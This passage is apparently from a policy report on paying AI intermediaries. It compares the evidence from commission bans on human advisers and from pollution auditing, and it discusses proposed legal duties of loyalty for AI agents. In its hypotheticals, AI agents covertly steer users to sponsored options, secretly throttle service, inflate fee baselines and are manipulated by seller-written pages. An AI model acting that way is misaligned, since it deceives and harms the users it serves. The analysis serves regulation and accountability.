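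The competition cases could end the sharing of data and software without changing that fee. An insurer that built its own pricing tool could still charge employers 30% of the amount it cut from claims.

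## What happened when human advisers and auditors were paid differently

AI intermediaries are too new for anyone to have measured the effects of a change in payment over several years. But governments have changed how human advisers and auditors are paid, and researchers have studied the results. One of the largest changes came at the end of 2012, when the UK banned investment advisers from taking commissions on the products they recommended.

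### The UK ban on commissions

Before the ban, the fund company usually paid the adviser out of what it charged the customer. Someone with £50,000 in a typical share fund paid £750 a year. About £250 of that went to the adviser, £125 to the online platform that held the investment and £375 to the fund company.

The new rules, known as the Retail Distribution Review, made advisers charge their customers directly. They also required higher qualifications and clearer descriptions of each firm's services. Because these changes arrived together, comparing the market before and after can't isolate the effect of the commission ban.

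The most detailed early comparison is Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review Post Implementation Review* (2014), which the consultancy wrote for the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or no commission rose. Some of these shifts happened abruptly around the date of the commission ban, so slower trends, such as the growth of online platforms, can't fully explain them. Advisers also became more likely to recommend tracker funds, which follow a market index and charge low fees.

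This is good evidence that commissions had influenced recommendations, but it doesn't prove that the new recommendations were better. If customers tolerate only a certain total cost, advisers might recommend cheap funds so that they can charge higher fees themselves. Europe Economics considered this possibility and noted that relatively expensive funds continued to attract money, which is some evidence against it.

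| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's initial payment | Typically 3% on ordinary funds, 5–7.5% on investment bonds | 1–3% |
| Adviser's yearly payment | About 0.5–0.75% | 0.5–1% |
| Fund company's yearly share | About 0.4–0.75% | About 0.54–0.71% |

These ranges come from several sources and cover different products, so they allow only a rough comparison. Europe Economics concluded that advisers' one-off charges were about the same as the old commissions and that their yearly charges had risen for at least some customers. Many customers were still confused about what they were paying, and few compared advisers on price. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions. Neither review could establish whether customers paid less in total.

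A later estimate suggests a small saving. Fedorova's *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year* reports that the accounting firm Grant Thornton put the average total cost of advice and investments at 2.86% a year just before the ban and 2.56% some years afterwards. On £50,000, that is a fall from £1,430 to £1,280 a year. Charges on tracker funds had been falling anyway, so the ban may not explain all of the saving.

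The ban also left part of the conflict of interest in place. Most advisers charged a percentage of the money invested, and many earned their fee only if the customer went ahead. Suppose a customer has £50,000 and could either invest it or pay off a mortgage. An adviser with a 3% initial charge earns £1,500 if the customer invests and nothing if the customer pays off the mortgage. In 2013, soon after the ban, the FCA also found that many fund companies and advisory firms had agreements that could work like commissions, and it then issued further guidance.

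### Whether people with little money lost access

Critics of the ban feared that people with small savings would lose access to advice. Under commissions, wealthier customers had often subsidised those with less to invest, and some firms ended these subsidies once they had to set their own charges. A 3% fee on £5,000 is only £150, which doesn't pay for much of an adviser's time.

The early figures are mixed. Europe Economics cited an estimate that 10–13% of people used professional advice before the ban and 7–10% after it. In the year to early 2014, advisers dropped about 310,000 clients as unprofitable but gained 820,000. They turned away only about 60,000 potential clients. Europe Economics concluded that few people who were willing to pay had failed to find an adviser.

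The larger problem was probably people who decided against advice after seeing its price. A survey-based estimate put their number at between 120,000 and 600,000 over the following year. Several banks had also stopped giving investment advice, which they had offered to many people with modest savings. The ban was at most a partial cause, because the banks' advice business had become less profitable and regulators had repeatedly caught them selling unsuitable investments. Losing some of this advice therefore did customers little harm.

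The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) reported that 4.1 million adults had received financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. This increase began more than four years after the ban, so it doesn't measure the ban's effect. MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market* reported that there were 36,400 advisers in 2019, slightly more than the 35,000 in 2012.

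But advisers mainly served wealthier people. The average advised customer had over £150,000 under advice. Among adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 54%, or about 8.4 million people, had received no formal help with investment decisions in the past year, and 37% held everything in cash. In the FCA's example, £10,000 held in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, but would have grown to £21,905 if invested. The comparison favours investing because it starts during a financial crisis. People most often didn't seek full advice because they didn't think they needed it, so price was not the only barrier.

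### The Dutch ban

The Netherlands banned commissions on complex products such as mortgages in 2013, and on most investment services in 2014. Its ban also covered protection insurance, such as life cover, which the UK had left out of its own ban. UK insurers had predicted that banning these commissions would ruin sales, but *Banning protection commissions* (van der Linden) reports that Dutch sales did not crash.

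The Dutch government commissioned two studies of the ban, one of the market and one of consumers' behaviour. The finance minister concluded from them in 2018 that the ban was effective, according to *Insurance distribution system* by the Dutch Association of Insurers, which had supported the ban. ODISSEI's research project description, *Consequences of a ban on commission-based financial advice*, notes that the upfront fees can be substantial and that the industry has reported fewer households seeking advice. As in the UK, those who still took advice may have got better advice while others went without.

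The choice of dates can also make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Dutch banks issued over 70% fewer structured products (investments whose returns follow a preset formula) in 2014 than in 2010. Structured Retail Products' *Looking back a ban that changed almost nothing* reports that the steepest fall came before the ban, as sellers prepared for it. An analysis that used 2012 as its baseline would have missed much of this change. The article gives more credit to transparency and standardisation than to the ban.

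### Estimates that try to isolate the effect

BVI's *Effects of inducement bans* (2023) used statistical models of household portfolios to study the British and Dutch bans. It estimated that quarterly returns rose by 0.04%, too little to distinguish from zero, and that people put €84 less into funds per quarter. BVI represents German fund companies and was arguing against a proposed European ban, so it had an interest in this result. The study's measure of returns covers households in general, which would dilute any benefit to those who take advice.

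By contrast, Sebastian, Noth and Grafe (2023) found that household wealth earned 1.5 to 2 percentage points more a year in OECD countries that banned commissions than in those that didn't. But the bans are unlikely to explain most of the gap. It is several times the 0.5% a year that UK advisers typically received in ongoing commissions, and much of a household's wealth never passes through an adviser. The countries also differ in pensions, taxes and much else.

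Better causal evidence comes from Israel, where the government cut fund commissions in 2013 by different amounts for different types of fund. *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice* uses these differences to separate the effect of the cuts from other changes in the market. It found that the reform substantially reduced funds' charges and that more money flowed into the funds as a result. This supports the view that lower commissions lead to lower prices for customers, but it doesn't settle whether the advice became more suitable. A cut also differs from a ban because advisers keep some commission and so have less need to charge customers a new fee.

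### Why trusting customers get advice that looks free

Even if commissions spoil advice, an honest adviser may not be able to win customers by charging them directly. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *How (not) to pay for advice*, explain why, citing a survey of about 6,000 Europeans who had recently bought financial products. More than half believed the advice had been completely independent, and only around 5% of those who bought through an adviser or broker said they had paid a direct fee.

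In the model, an adviser recommends either a basic product, which sells at cost, or a premium one. He estimates the probability q that the premium product suits the customer better. He receives a commission t if the customer buys it, and loses an amount ρ, such as a fine, if the customer ends up with the wrong product. He recommends the premium product when

q > 1/2 − t / (2ρ).

If a mistake costs an adviser $100 and he earns no commission, he recommends the premium product when it is more likely than not to be suitable. A $40 commission lowers that threshold from 50% to 30%. With a $100 commission, he recommends the product to everyone.

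Inderst and Ottaviani distinguish between wary and naive customers. Wary customers can't see the commission, but they can see the price. They infer that a product with a large profit margin pays a large commission, so they discount the advice. The seller then does best by pricing the product at cost, which leaves no margin to pay for steering, and earning its profit from a fee for the advice.

Naive customers think that the adviser always uses the 50% threshold. Suppose such a customer expects a 30% chance that the adviser will recommend the premium product. If the seller raises the product's price by $100 and the adviser cuts his fee by $30, the customer thinks he will pay the same on average. But the higher price also funds a commission, and the adviser now recommends the product 60% of the time. The customer saves $30 on the fee and pays an extra $60 on average for the product. Each further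 price rise and fee cut is profitable, so the fee falls to zero and the advice looks free.

Competition limits how much sellers can take from naive customers, but in the model sellers still earn more from them than from wary ones, so they have little reason to educate them. A ban on commissions helps naive customers because it removes the bias they can't see. Mandatory disclosure would also help if it made them wary, but in Salvi and colleagues' book-buying experiment, labels and a warning had only a small effect.

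A ban can make advice worse for wary customers. Suppose the premium product suits one customer in ten, a wrong recommendation costs the adviser $100, and he can run a check that shows which product suits the customer. Without checking, he can recommend the basic product to everyone and lose an average of $10 per customer.

| Commission | Adviser's best average result without checking | Average result with checking, before its cost | Most he would pay for the check |
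|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$10 | $0 | $10 |
| $40 | −$10 | $4 | $14 |
| $80 | −$10 | $8 | $18 |
| $100 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

If checking whether a customer needs the specialised product costs $12, the adviser does it with a $40 commission but not without one. A moderate commission therefore makes him look for the few customers who need the product, while a very large one makes him sell it to everybody. A ban on commissions is safest where customers are trusting and the products are simple. A Dutch central bank working paper also found that a ban's outcome depends on how alert customers are to advisers' incentives, according to Central Banking's *Netherlands Bank paper trials ban on commission*.

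The UK experience partly fits the model. Once commissions ended, advisers changed what they recommended and began to charge fees. But the basic model assumes that people will pay whatever they believe the advice is worth, and some UK customers wouldn't. Inderst and Ottaviani suggest that customers may dislike a fee they are certain to pay upfront more than a larger cost inside a product. UK advisers reduced this problem by charging only when the customer invested, which kept more people in the market but also preserved the adviser's incentive to recommend investing.

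### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Factories could choose auditors known for leniency, and paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, had their audits under new rules:

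- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest 40,000 or 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reform reduced such false reports by 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest firms.

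About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group were also polluting less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions. The size of this estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, which Duflo and colleagues think were genuine. When they capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

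The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the reformed group received every part. Reported pollution in that group jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change may have had its own effect. But the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

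Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a side payment from the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements. The results therefore support changing who chooses the auditor, who pays and how the work is checked. They don't show that paying auditors from a central pool would have been enough on its own.

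### Estate agents selling their own homes

Estate agents work for a share of the sale price, so they earn more when the client does. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared the homes that agents sold for clients with their own. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after allowing for observable differences between the houses.

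An extra 3.7% on a $300,000 house is $11,100. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns $166.50 by holding out for that sum on a client's behalf, but gets all of it when he sells his own house. The same weak incentive makes a bill negotiator skip a worthwhile call.

The study did not assign houses to agents at random. Agents may keep their homes in better condition or be in less of a hurry to move, and some clients would gladly accept a lower price to sell sooner. Even so, the longer wait and the higher price are both what we would expect from the incentive.

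### Advisers who followed their own bad advice

For financial advisers, comparing what they do for themselves with what they do for clients gave a different result. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined the records of two Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013. These covered nearly 500,000 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers, who earned commissions on the funds they sold.

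The advisers recommended frequent trading, funds that had recently done well and expensive active management, in which a manager tries to beat the market. All of this tends to reduce returns. The advisers invested their own money in the same way, which suggests that commissions were not the only reason for their advice. Their own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for their clients' funds. After costs, both groups trailed comparable market benchmarks by about 3 percentage points a year, or roughly C$1,660 for the average client, who had about C$55,300.

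To test whether advisers held expensive funds only to persuade clients to buy them, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed advisers who had left the industry and no longer had clients to persuade. These former advisers still chased past returns and bought expensive funds. The researchers also studied clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died or retired, to check that advisers were influencing clients and not just attracting like-minded ones.

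If an adviser sincerely believes that an expensive fund will do better, replacing his commission with a flat fee won't change his mind. Better training or seeing his own results might. But commissions could still have helped create or preserve these beliefs. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that other advisers may be more self-interested, and that a firm elsewhere could respond to its incentives by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in expensive products.

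In the UK, recommendations changed abruptly when commissions ended, which shows that incentives matter for some advisers. The Canadian study suggests that bad advice can remain after such a reform, so a ban on commissions might recover only a small share of the 3-point shortfall.

### What carries over to AI services

A human adviser may need almost as much time for a client with £5,000 as for one with £150,000. Software can serve another client at little extra cost, so an AI provider that charges users directly could afford to accept people whom human advisers turn away. A ban on commissions should therefore reduce access to AI intermediaries less than it reduces access to human advisers. It could still shut some people out, because most people don't pay for an AI assistant. Even cheap services may go unused. The FCA found that only 1.3% of UK adults had used automated financial advice in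 the previous year, partly because people were wary of unfamiliar brands, although that was before ChatGPT made such services familiar.

Cheap computing also weakens the theoretical case for commissions. In the specialised product example, the adviser needed a commission to justify a $12 check. An AI intermediary might do the same check for 50 cents, and would then do it without a commission, because avoiding mistakes is worth $10 to its provider.

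This holds only if bad recommendations cost the provider money. If users rarely discover mistakes, so that a mistake costs the provider $1 on average instead of $100, the check is worth 10 cents and the provider skips it. A commission of just $1 then makes it most profitable to recommend the premium product to everyone. This may be the more realistic case, because many users of AI intermediaries can't judge the result.

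Wary customers may also protect naive ones less when the intermediary is an AI. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a seller that must make everyone the same offer will give honest terms if enough customers are wary. If it can make separate offers, the naive customers lose this protection. An AI intermediary can tailor its answer to each user at almost no cost, so someone who asks for a neutral comparison table may get the cheapest flight while a more trusting user gets the sponsored one.

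Software's clearest advantage over human advisers is that it is easier to test. Levitt and Syverson had to compare different houses, and Linnainmaa and colleagues needed years of trading records to separate advisers' beliefs from their self-interest. A researcher can give an AI model the same request a thousand times and change only the commission, as Wu and colleagues did with flights.

An AI model has no home or savings, so nobody can check whether it follows its own advice. The nearest equivalent is to run the model with and without the provider's commercial instructions. If it recommends expensive funds in both cases, the cause is something other than those instructions, perhaps training data full of fund marketing, and removing future commissions may not correct it. The comparison can't rule out a commercial bias that both versions share, and neither can a comparison of ChatGPT accounts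 with and without ads.

The Gujarat result applies most directly to the companies that do this testing. A tester that an AI provider chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as the old pollution auditors had. A regulator could instead assign testers at random, pay them from a levy on all providers and have a second tester repeat a sample of the work. Repeating a test costs far less with software than with factory emissions, so the sample could be larger than 20%. But the Gujarat regulator could also fine or close a factory, and accurate tests would do less to improve an AI intermediary if a bad result had no consequences for its provider.

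Bad advice from an AI model also affects many more people, because a single model can give the same bad advice to everyone who uses it. Human advisers make different mistakes from one another. In the Canadian data, clients of advisers whose own investment returns were in the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points less a year than clients of advisers in the top tenth. Europe Economics warned in 2014 that an error in automated advice could cause problems throughout the system, though it would also leave a ready-made trail of evidence.

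A bias that costs 10 million users $2 each costs them $20 million in total, but gives no single user much reason to complain. Someone examining the provider's records could see the whole pattern, which would be much harder to piece together from the files of thousands of separate advisers. The provider could then correct the model for every user at once, whereas the Canadian firms would have had to persuade thousands of advisers to give up beliefs that guided how they invested their own savings.

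## Proposals for a legal duty of loyalty for AI agents

In the three-hotel example, the provider ranked the hotels as the traveller would only when its fee was a share of his surplus, which nobody can bill for. Every workable fee gives the provider some way to gain at the user's expense. Several lawyers and policy researchers therefore want a legal duty of loyalty to the user, which would regulate the provider's conduct directly, however the provider is paid.

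Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies, gives the example of an AI agent buying an airline ticket. The user can't tell whether the agent found the best fare or charged more and took a cut, and the agent may have better information than the airline about how much the user would pay. Hubbard wants policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company. Her recommendations include fiduciary duties for AI agents that do the work of human agents, mandatory audits, and data protection as strong as AI companies already give their business customers.

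### Why existing agency law may not be enough

Human agents already owe their clients a duty of loyalty. According to Cheong and colleagues, US agency law forbids agents to take undisclosed commissions and lets them serve clients with conflicting interests only if every client gives informed consent. An agent who breaks these rules may have to give up the profit and also pay for the harm. A human travel agent who secretly took $33 for booking Hotel B could have to give up the whole $33, even though the traveller lost only $30 of surplus.

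In an August 2026 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that these rules already apply to AI providers. The software can't owe a duty, because the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. The company behind it probably isn't the user's legal agent either, since agency requires the client to have direct control over the agent's actions. Several companies share that control, and users have no contract with most of them. They therefore treat agency law as a template for new legislation.

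Marks, by contrast, argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can decide from the facts whether an AI system's relationship with its users is fiduciary, as they have long done for other new kinds of relationships. They would look at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself and how users rely on it. The resulting duty would bar kickbacks, and companies could not escape it through standard terms of service.

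Marks's approach would work best against a service that asks users to trust it. Pine told users that its incentives were "100% aligned" with theirs, which would help a user argue that Pine had taken on a duty of loyalty. That argument would be harder to make against a general chatbot that shows labelled ads. Courts would also rule on one case at a time, and only after someone had discovered a breach and could afford to sue. Legislation could settle whether a whole class of services owes this duty.

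Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, propose that engineers use agency law as a specification of the harms that software should avoid. They find that current work on aligning AI with human values leaves out the duties to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest. Their approach would help a provider that wants to build a loyal agent, but it doesn't by itself give users a legal claim against a provider that doesn't.

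### The four obligations in the Stanford brief

Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose the duty on both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent to users. These companies would have to:

- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees or revenue sharing;
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
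- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The rule on data follows the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty if they use a client's information to trade shares, even if the client loses nothing. The consent rule is deliberately narrow because an agent that asked permission at every step would save its user little work.

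The duty would apply only when an agent acts with delegated authority, and only to the delegated task. This limit is modeled on ERISA, the employee-benefits law in the Tiara Yachts case, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where professionals already have similar duties. Starting there makes the plan easier to carry out but would leave travel and shopping agents until later.

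They want disclosure but don't rely on it. A user may have let an agent accept a website's terms without pausing, so no person reads the disclosure when it matters. They also consider private lawsuits too weak, because the traveller never hears of Hotel A, and even if he did, few people would sue over $30. They therefore want companies to report incidents involving financial damage or unauthorised actions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator.

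The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for disclosure of payments that might affect the credibility of an endorsement. But its AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". It is unclear how the FTC would treat an agent that secretly favours a partner.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. He released a discussion draft on 29 June (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Senate referred it to its commerce committee, where it was still pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, Warner will have to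 reintroduce it.

The June draft would let people appoint an AI agent to act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers. Platforms would have to give these agents access on fair terms and treat rival agents no worse than their own. In return, every company offering such an agent would have to register with the FTC.

A summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) calls the agents' main obligation a duty of loyalty, though the draft doesn't use that phrase. The draft bars an agent from managing a user's purchases, accounts or online interactions in a way that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user", causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of its actions, which the user can ask to see.

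Nobody could waive these duties, even with the user's consent, so the draft, which bans all use of the agent's data for advertising, profiling or sale, is stricter on data than the Stanford brief. For example, OpenAI now uses ChatGPT conversations to choose ads, but if ChatGPT acted as a registered agent, the company could not do the same with what it learned from that work.

The draft would require a provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply with the duty, and would hold it responsible for any pattern of violations. In setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a bias that costs a million users $2 each could lead to a large fine. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue.

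The draft has two gaps in its coverage of steering. It applies only to agents authorised to deal with large platforms, so it would not cover a chatbot that just recommends a hotel or an agent that deals only with small sellers. It also defines the agent as software and forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", but the money from steering goes to the provider. A court would probably treat the provider's gain as a benefit to the agent, and the separate ban on foreseeable harm would cover many of the same cases, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming the provider.

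### How the duty applies to each way of being paid

Fiduciary law has different rules for different conflicts. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the law for human professionals bans self-dealing, limits acting under a conflict, and requires professionals to disclose conflicts and eliminate them where possible. The table applies three sets of rules to the payment arrangements. The second column treats the provider as if it were a human agent.

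| Provider's conduct | Agency law for human agents | Genasci Smith and colleagues | Warner's June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a commission and books the best hotel | Allowed with informed consent | Allowed if disclosed | No express ban |
| Books a worse hotel for a higher commission | Breach without informed consent | Forbidden if the harm is material | Forbidden, even with consent |
| Secretly gives a subscriber a weaker model | Probably a breach | Not specifically covered | Probably forbidden |
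| Raises the baseline after doing the work | Probably a breach | Not specifically covered | Unclear |

These rules would all forbid providers from favouring options that pay them more at the user's expense. None would ban commissions outright, although the UK has done so for investment advice. A provider that always booked the traveller's best hotel could still collect a commission from that hotel if it met any disclosure rule. If the traveller's $30 loss counted as material, a provider that booked Hotel B to earn the extra $24 would breach the Stanford brief's rule on steering, even if it had disclosed every commission rate.

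A subscription provider that cuts quality is harder to judge, because a duty of loyalty can't sensibly require unlimited work for a fixed fee. Spending another $3 to find Hotel A would be worth it, since the traveller gains $30. If finding A cost the provider $12, the traveller's $30 gain would still exceed that cost, but the provider would lose money on a $10 fee.

A more useful distinction is whether the provider discloses the limits on its service. Cheong and colleagues count undisclosed throttling of lower-paying users as a straightforward breach of loyalty. Openly offering a cheap plan with a smaller model would be different. Disclosure can therefore do more to solve this problem than to solve steering, provided that the subscriber can choose another plan. The Stanford brief's four obligations mostly concern outside commercial ties, the provider's own products, and data, so they don't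 clearly cover cuts in computing.

Whether a share-of-savings fee raises a loyalty problem depends largely on who sets the baseline and when. A traveller who agreed beforehand to a baseline of $300, knowing that rooms normally cost $240, simply made a poor bargain, but a provider that chose the figure afterwards set its own pay. The appeals court in Tiara Yachts held that an insurer with similar power over its own fee could be a fiduciary.

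Neither of the new proposals directly addresses this. The Stanford brief's disclosure rule covers ties to third parties, but a provider can inflate a baseline without involving one. Warner's draft explicitly lets providers charge users fees but doesn't specify how to calculate them. A ban on harming users while managing their accounts may or may not cover an inflated invoice. Requiring the provider to fix the baseline in writing before it starts would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, though it would not stop the provider from choosing the low-quality Hotel C.

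### What a regulator would need to see

To prove steering, a regulator would need the provider's contracts with sellers, the instructions and ranking rules it gave the agent, and the options and prices available at the time. The records in Warner's draft might not be enough. They cover the actions an agent took, so a log could include the booking at Hotel B but not the fact that Hotel A had a room.

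Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that reliable records of why an agent acted don't yet exist. She also expects that a plausible mistake about what a user wants will be hard to distinguish from favouritism. For example, an agent may wrongly guess that a user values a hotel's price more than its location without being disloyal.

Both problems are more serious for a single booking than for thousands. Suppose a regulator finds 1,000 bookings in which an agent chose between two hotels and picked the worse one for the user. If the mistakes had nothing to do with commissions, and the worse hotel was equally likely to be the one paying more, about 500 of the mistakes would favour the higher-paying hotel, and chance would rarely push the number above 530. A count of 700 would need an explanation, but it might be an innocent one, such as hotels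 with high commissions also writing better descriptions. To test this, the regulator would want to change only the commission and run the agent again, much as researchers have done in audits of simulated booking assistants.

Some researchers have turned the legal duties into automatic tests, but the results depend on how the researchers define loyalty. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) counts a negotiating agent as loyal if it never commits the user to terms worse than the user's limit. The agent in Riedl and Desai's example would pass despite ignoring the $425 offer, because the $450 it paid was within the user's $500 limit. The benchmark reports the user's surplus separately, and a regulator would have to examine that too.

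Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests for conflicts of interest more directly. Its 47 scenarios include checks on whether payment from a vendor influenced the agent's decision. Fixed rules score the clear-cut questions, and a language model judges whether the whole response meets the expected duties. A regulator would still need to test the product people actually use, with the provider's real commission rates.

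The regulator would need different records to detect the other breaches. For a secret cut in quality, it would compare what the provider had promised with logs of which model handled each request and how much computing it used. For an inflated baseline, it would want the user's old bill, any offer available before the negotiation, and the baselines the provider used for similar customers.

Warner's draft would let independent bodies certify agents, and a certificate would create a presumption that the provider had complied. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that got most of its revenue from one provider or platform. But a certifier could still get a tenth of its income from each of ten clients, any of which could leave for a more lenient rival. The draft doesn't specify who would choose or pay the certifier, two of the things that changed for Gujarat's pollution auditors.

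### Objections to the duty

Registration, certification and constant record-keeping cost money, and a large company can spread the cost over more users than a small one. The draft would let the FTC accept registration by self-attestation, which would lower the cost of registering. But its definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so they would also have to register before using the platform access the draft would create.

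Critics can also object that "best interest" is too vague a standard for software. Cheong and colleagues note that the duty of care for doctors or brokers rests on licensing, case law and professional codes, and that AI agents have no equivalent. A court can't tell from a good benchmark score how careful an agent ought to be. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, reply that if companies can't ensure their agents act in good faith, that is an argument against deploying them.

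This reply is persuasive for commissions, since a provider knows who pays it and can decide how to instruct its model. It is weaker for honest mistakes about a user's taste, which even a careful human agent makes. Owens and Law give the example of an agent obliged to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, but the vagueness they dismiss lies mostly in those criteria. A statute could reduce the problem by forbidding specific conduct, such as ranking sellers by what they pay, and keeping the general standard for unforeseen cases.

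The duty could also discourage free services. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to strain businesses that depend on advertising and profiling, and to push them towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by companies. Desai and Riedl cite a news report that only 2% of households pay for generative AI, so the change might leave many people with a worse service or none. The loss would be smaller if providers could still earn uniform commissions from sellers. The draft appears to allow these as long as they don't lead to worse choices for the user, but low rates bring in little money, as the earlier example of a 2% commission showed.

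A provider's directors also have duties to shareholders, who may want the commission income. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and financial companies already manage duties to shareholders alongside duties to patients and clients, and that the duties to patients and clients sometimes take priority. A statute would make this easier, because directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. Marks would also limit the duty to each particular use of the system, so a company wouldn't owe loyalty to all its users in everything it does.

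Conflicts between users are harder to resolve. The same provider may run agents for a landlord and a tenant, as Anthropic did for buyers and sellers in Project Deal. A human estate agent would need informed consent from both sides to represent them both. Giving each user a separate agent that keeps their information confidential might be enough to protect them, but the provider would still design both agents and could profit from closing a deal.

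Loyalty to the user also cannot be absolute. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to serve its user could be dangerous. Even human agents have no duty to follow unlawful instructions. A law would therefore have to distinguish safety rules from commercial preferences that a provider presents as safety rules, such as blocking a rival shop for "security".

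FTC enforcement also carries a political risk. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An administration could use its power over registration to favour or punish particular AI companies.

### Agents that users control

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues for changing who runs the agent. The likely default is a "platform agent", which a company such as Amazon or Google runs in its own interest. The paper instead proposes "agent advocates", which users control and which act only for them. An agent advocate could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see what it does and what data it collects.

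If the traveller ran his own agent, no hotel could pay the agent's operator to favour Hotel B, because he would be the operator. He would also write the agent's standing instructions. He would pay for the computing, so he would have good reason to spend $3 on the search that finds Hotel A. He would no longer need a duty of loyalty from a provider, since no provider would stand between him and the hotels.

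The user could still get biased advice. The model might have learned from marketing material, and its developer might own a shop or sell advertising. Booking sites could sell positions in the lists the agent reads. Sellers would also have more reason to write pages that manipulate the agent directly, and a small operator might be less able to defend against this than a large company.

Kapoor and colleagues think agent advocates need affordable computing and capable open models, which anyone can download and run. They also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents, and Warner's right of access would largely do this. They suggest digital credentials that identify an agent and could certify its duty to its user, and clearinghouses that would monitor dealings between agents for fraud and collusion.

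Convenience may be the biggest obstacle to agent advocates. Platform companies already have the users, data and engineers, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They assume that few people will build their own agents and that small companies will supply most agent advocates. They concede that the profit motive that shapes platform agents would affect these companies too, since they would have to charge somebody. A small company could begin with a subscription and add commissions once users depended on it. To protect those users, agent advocates would need the same legal duty as any other AI intermediary, although users who could take their data and instructions to a competitor would find it easier to leave.
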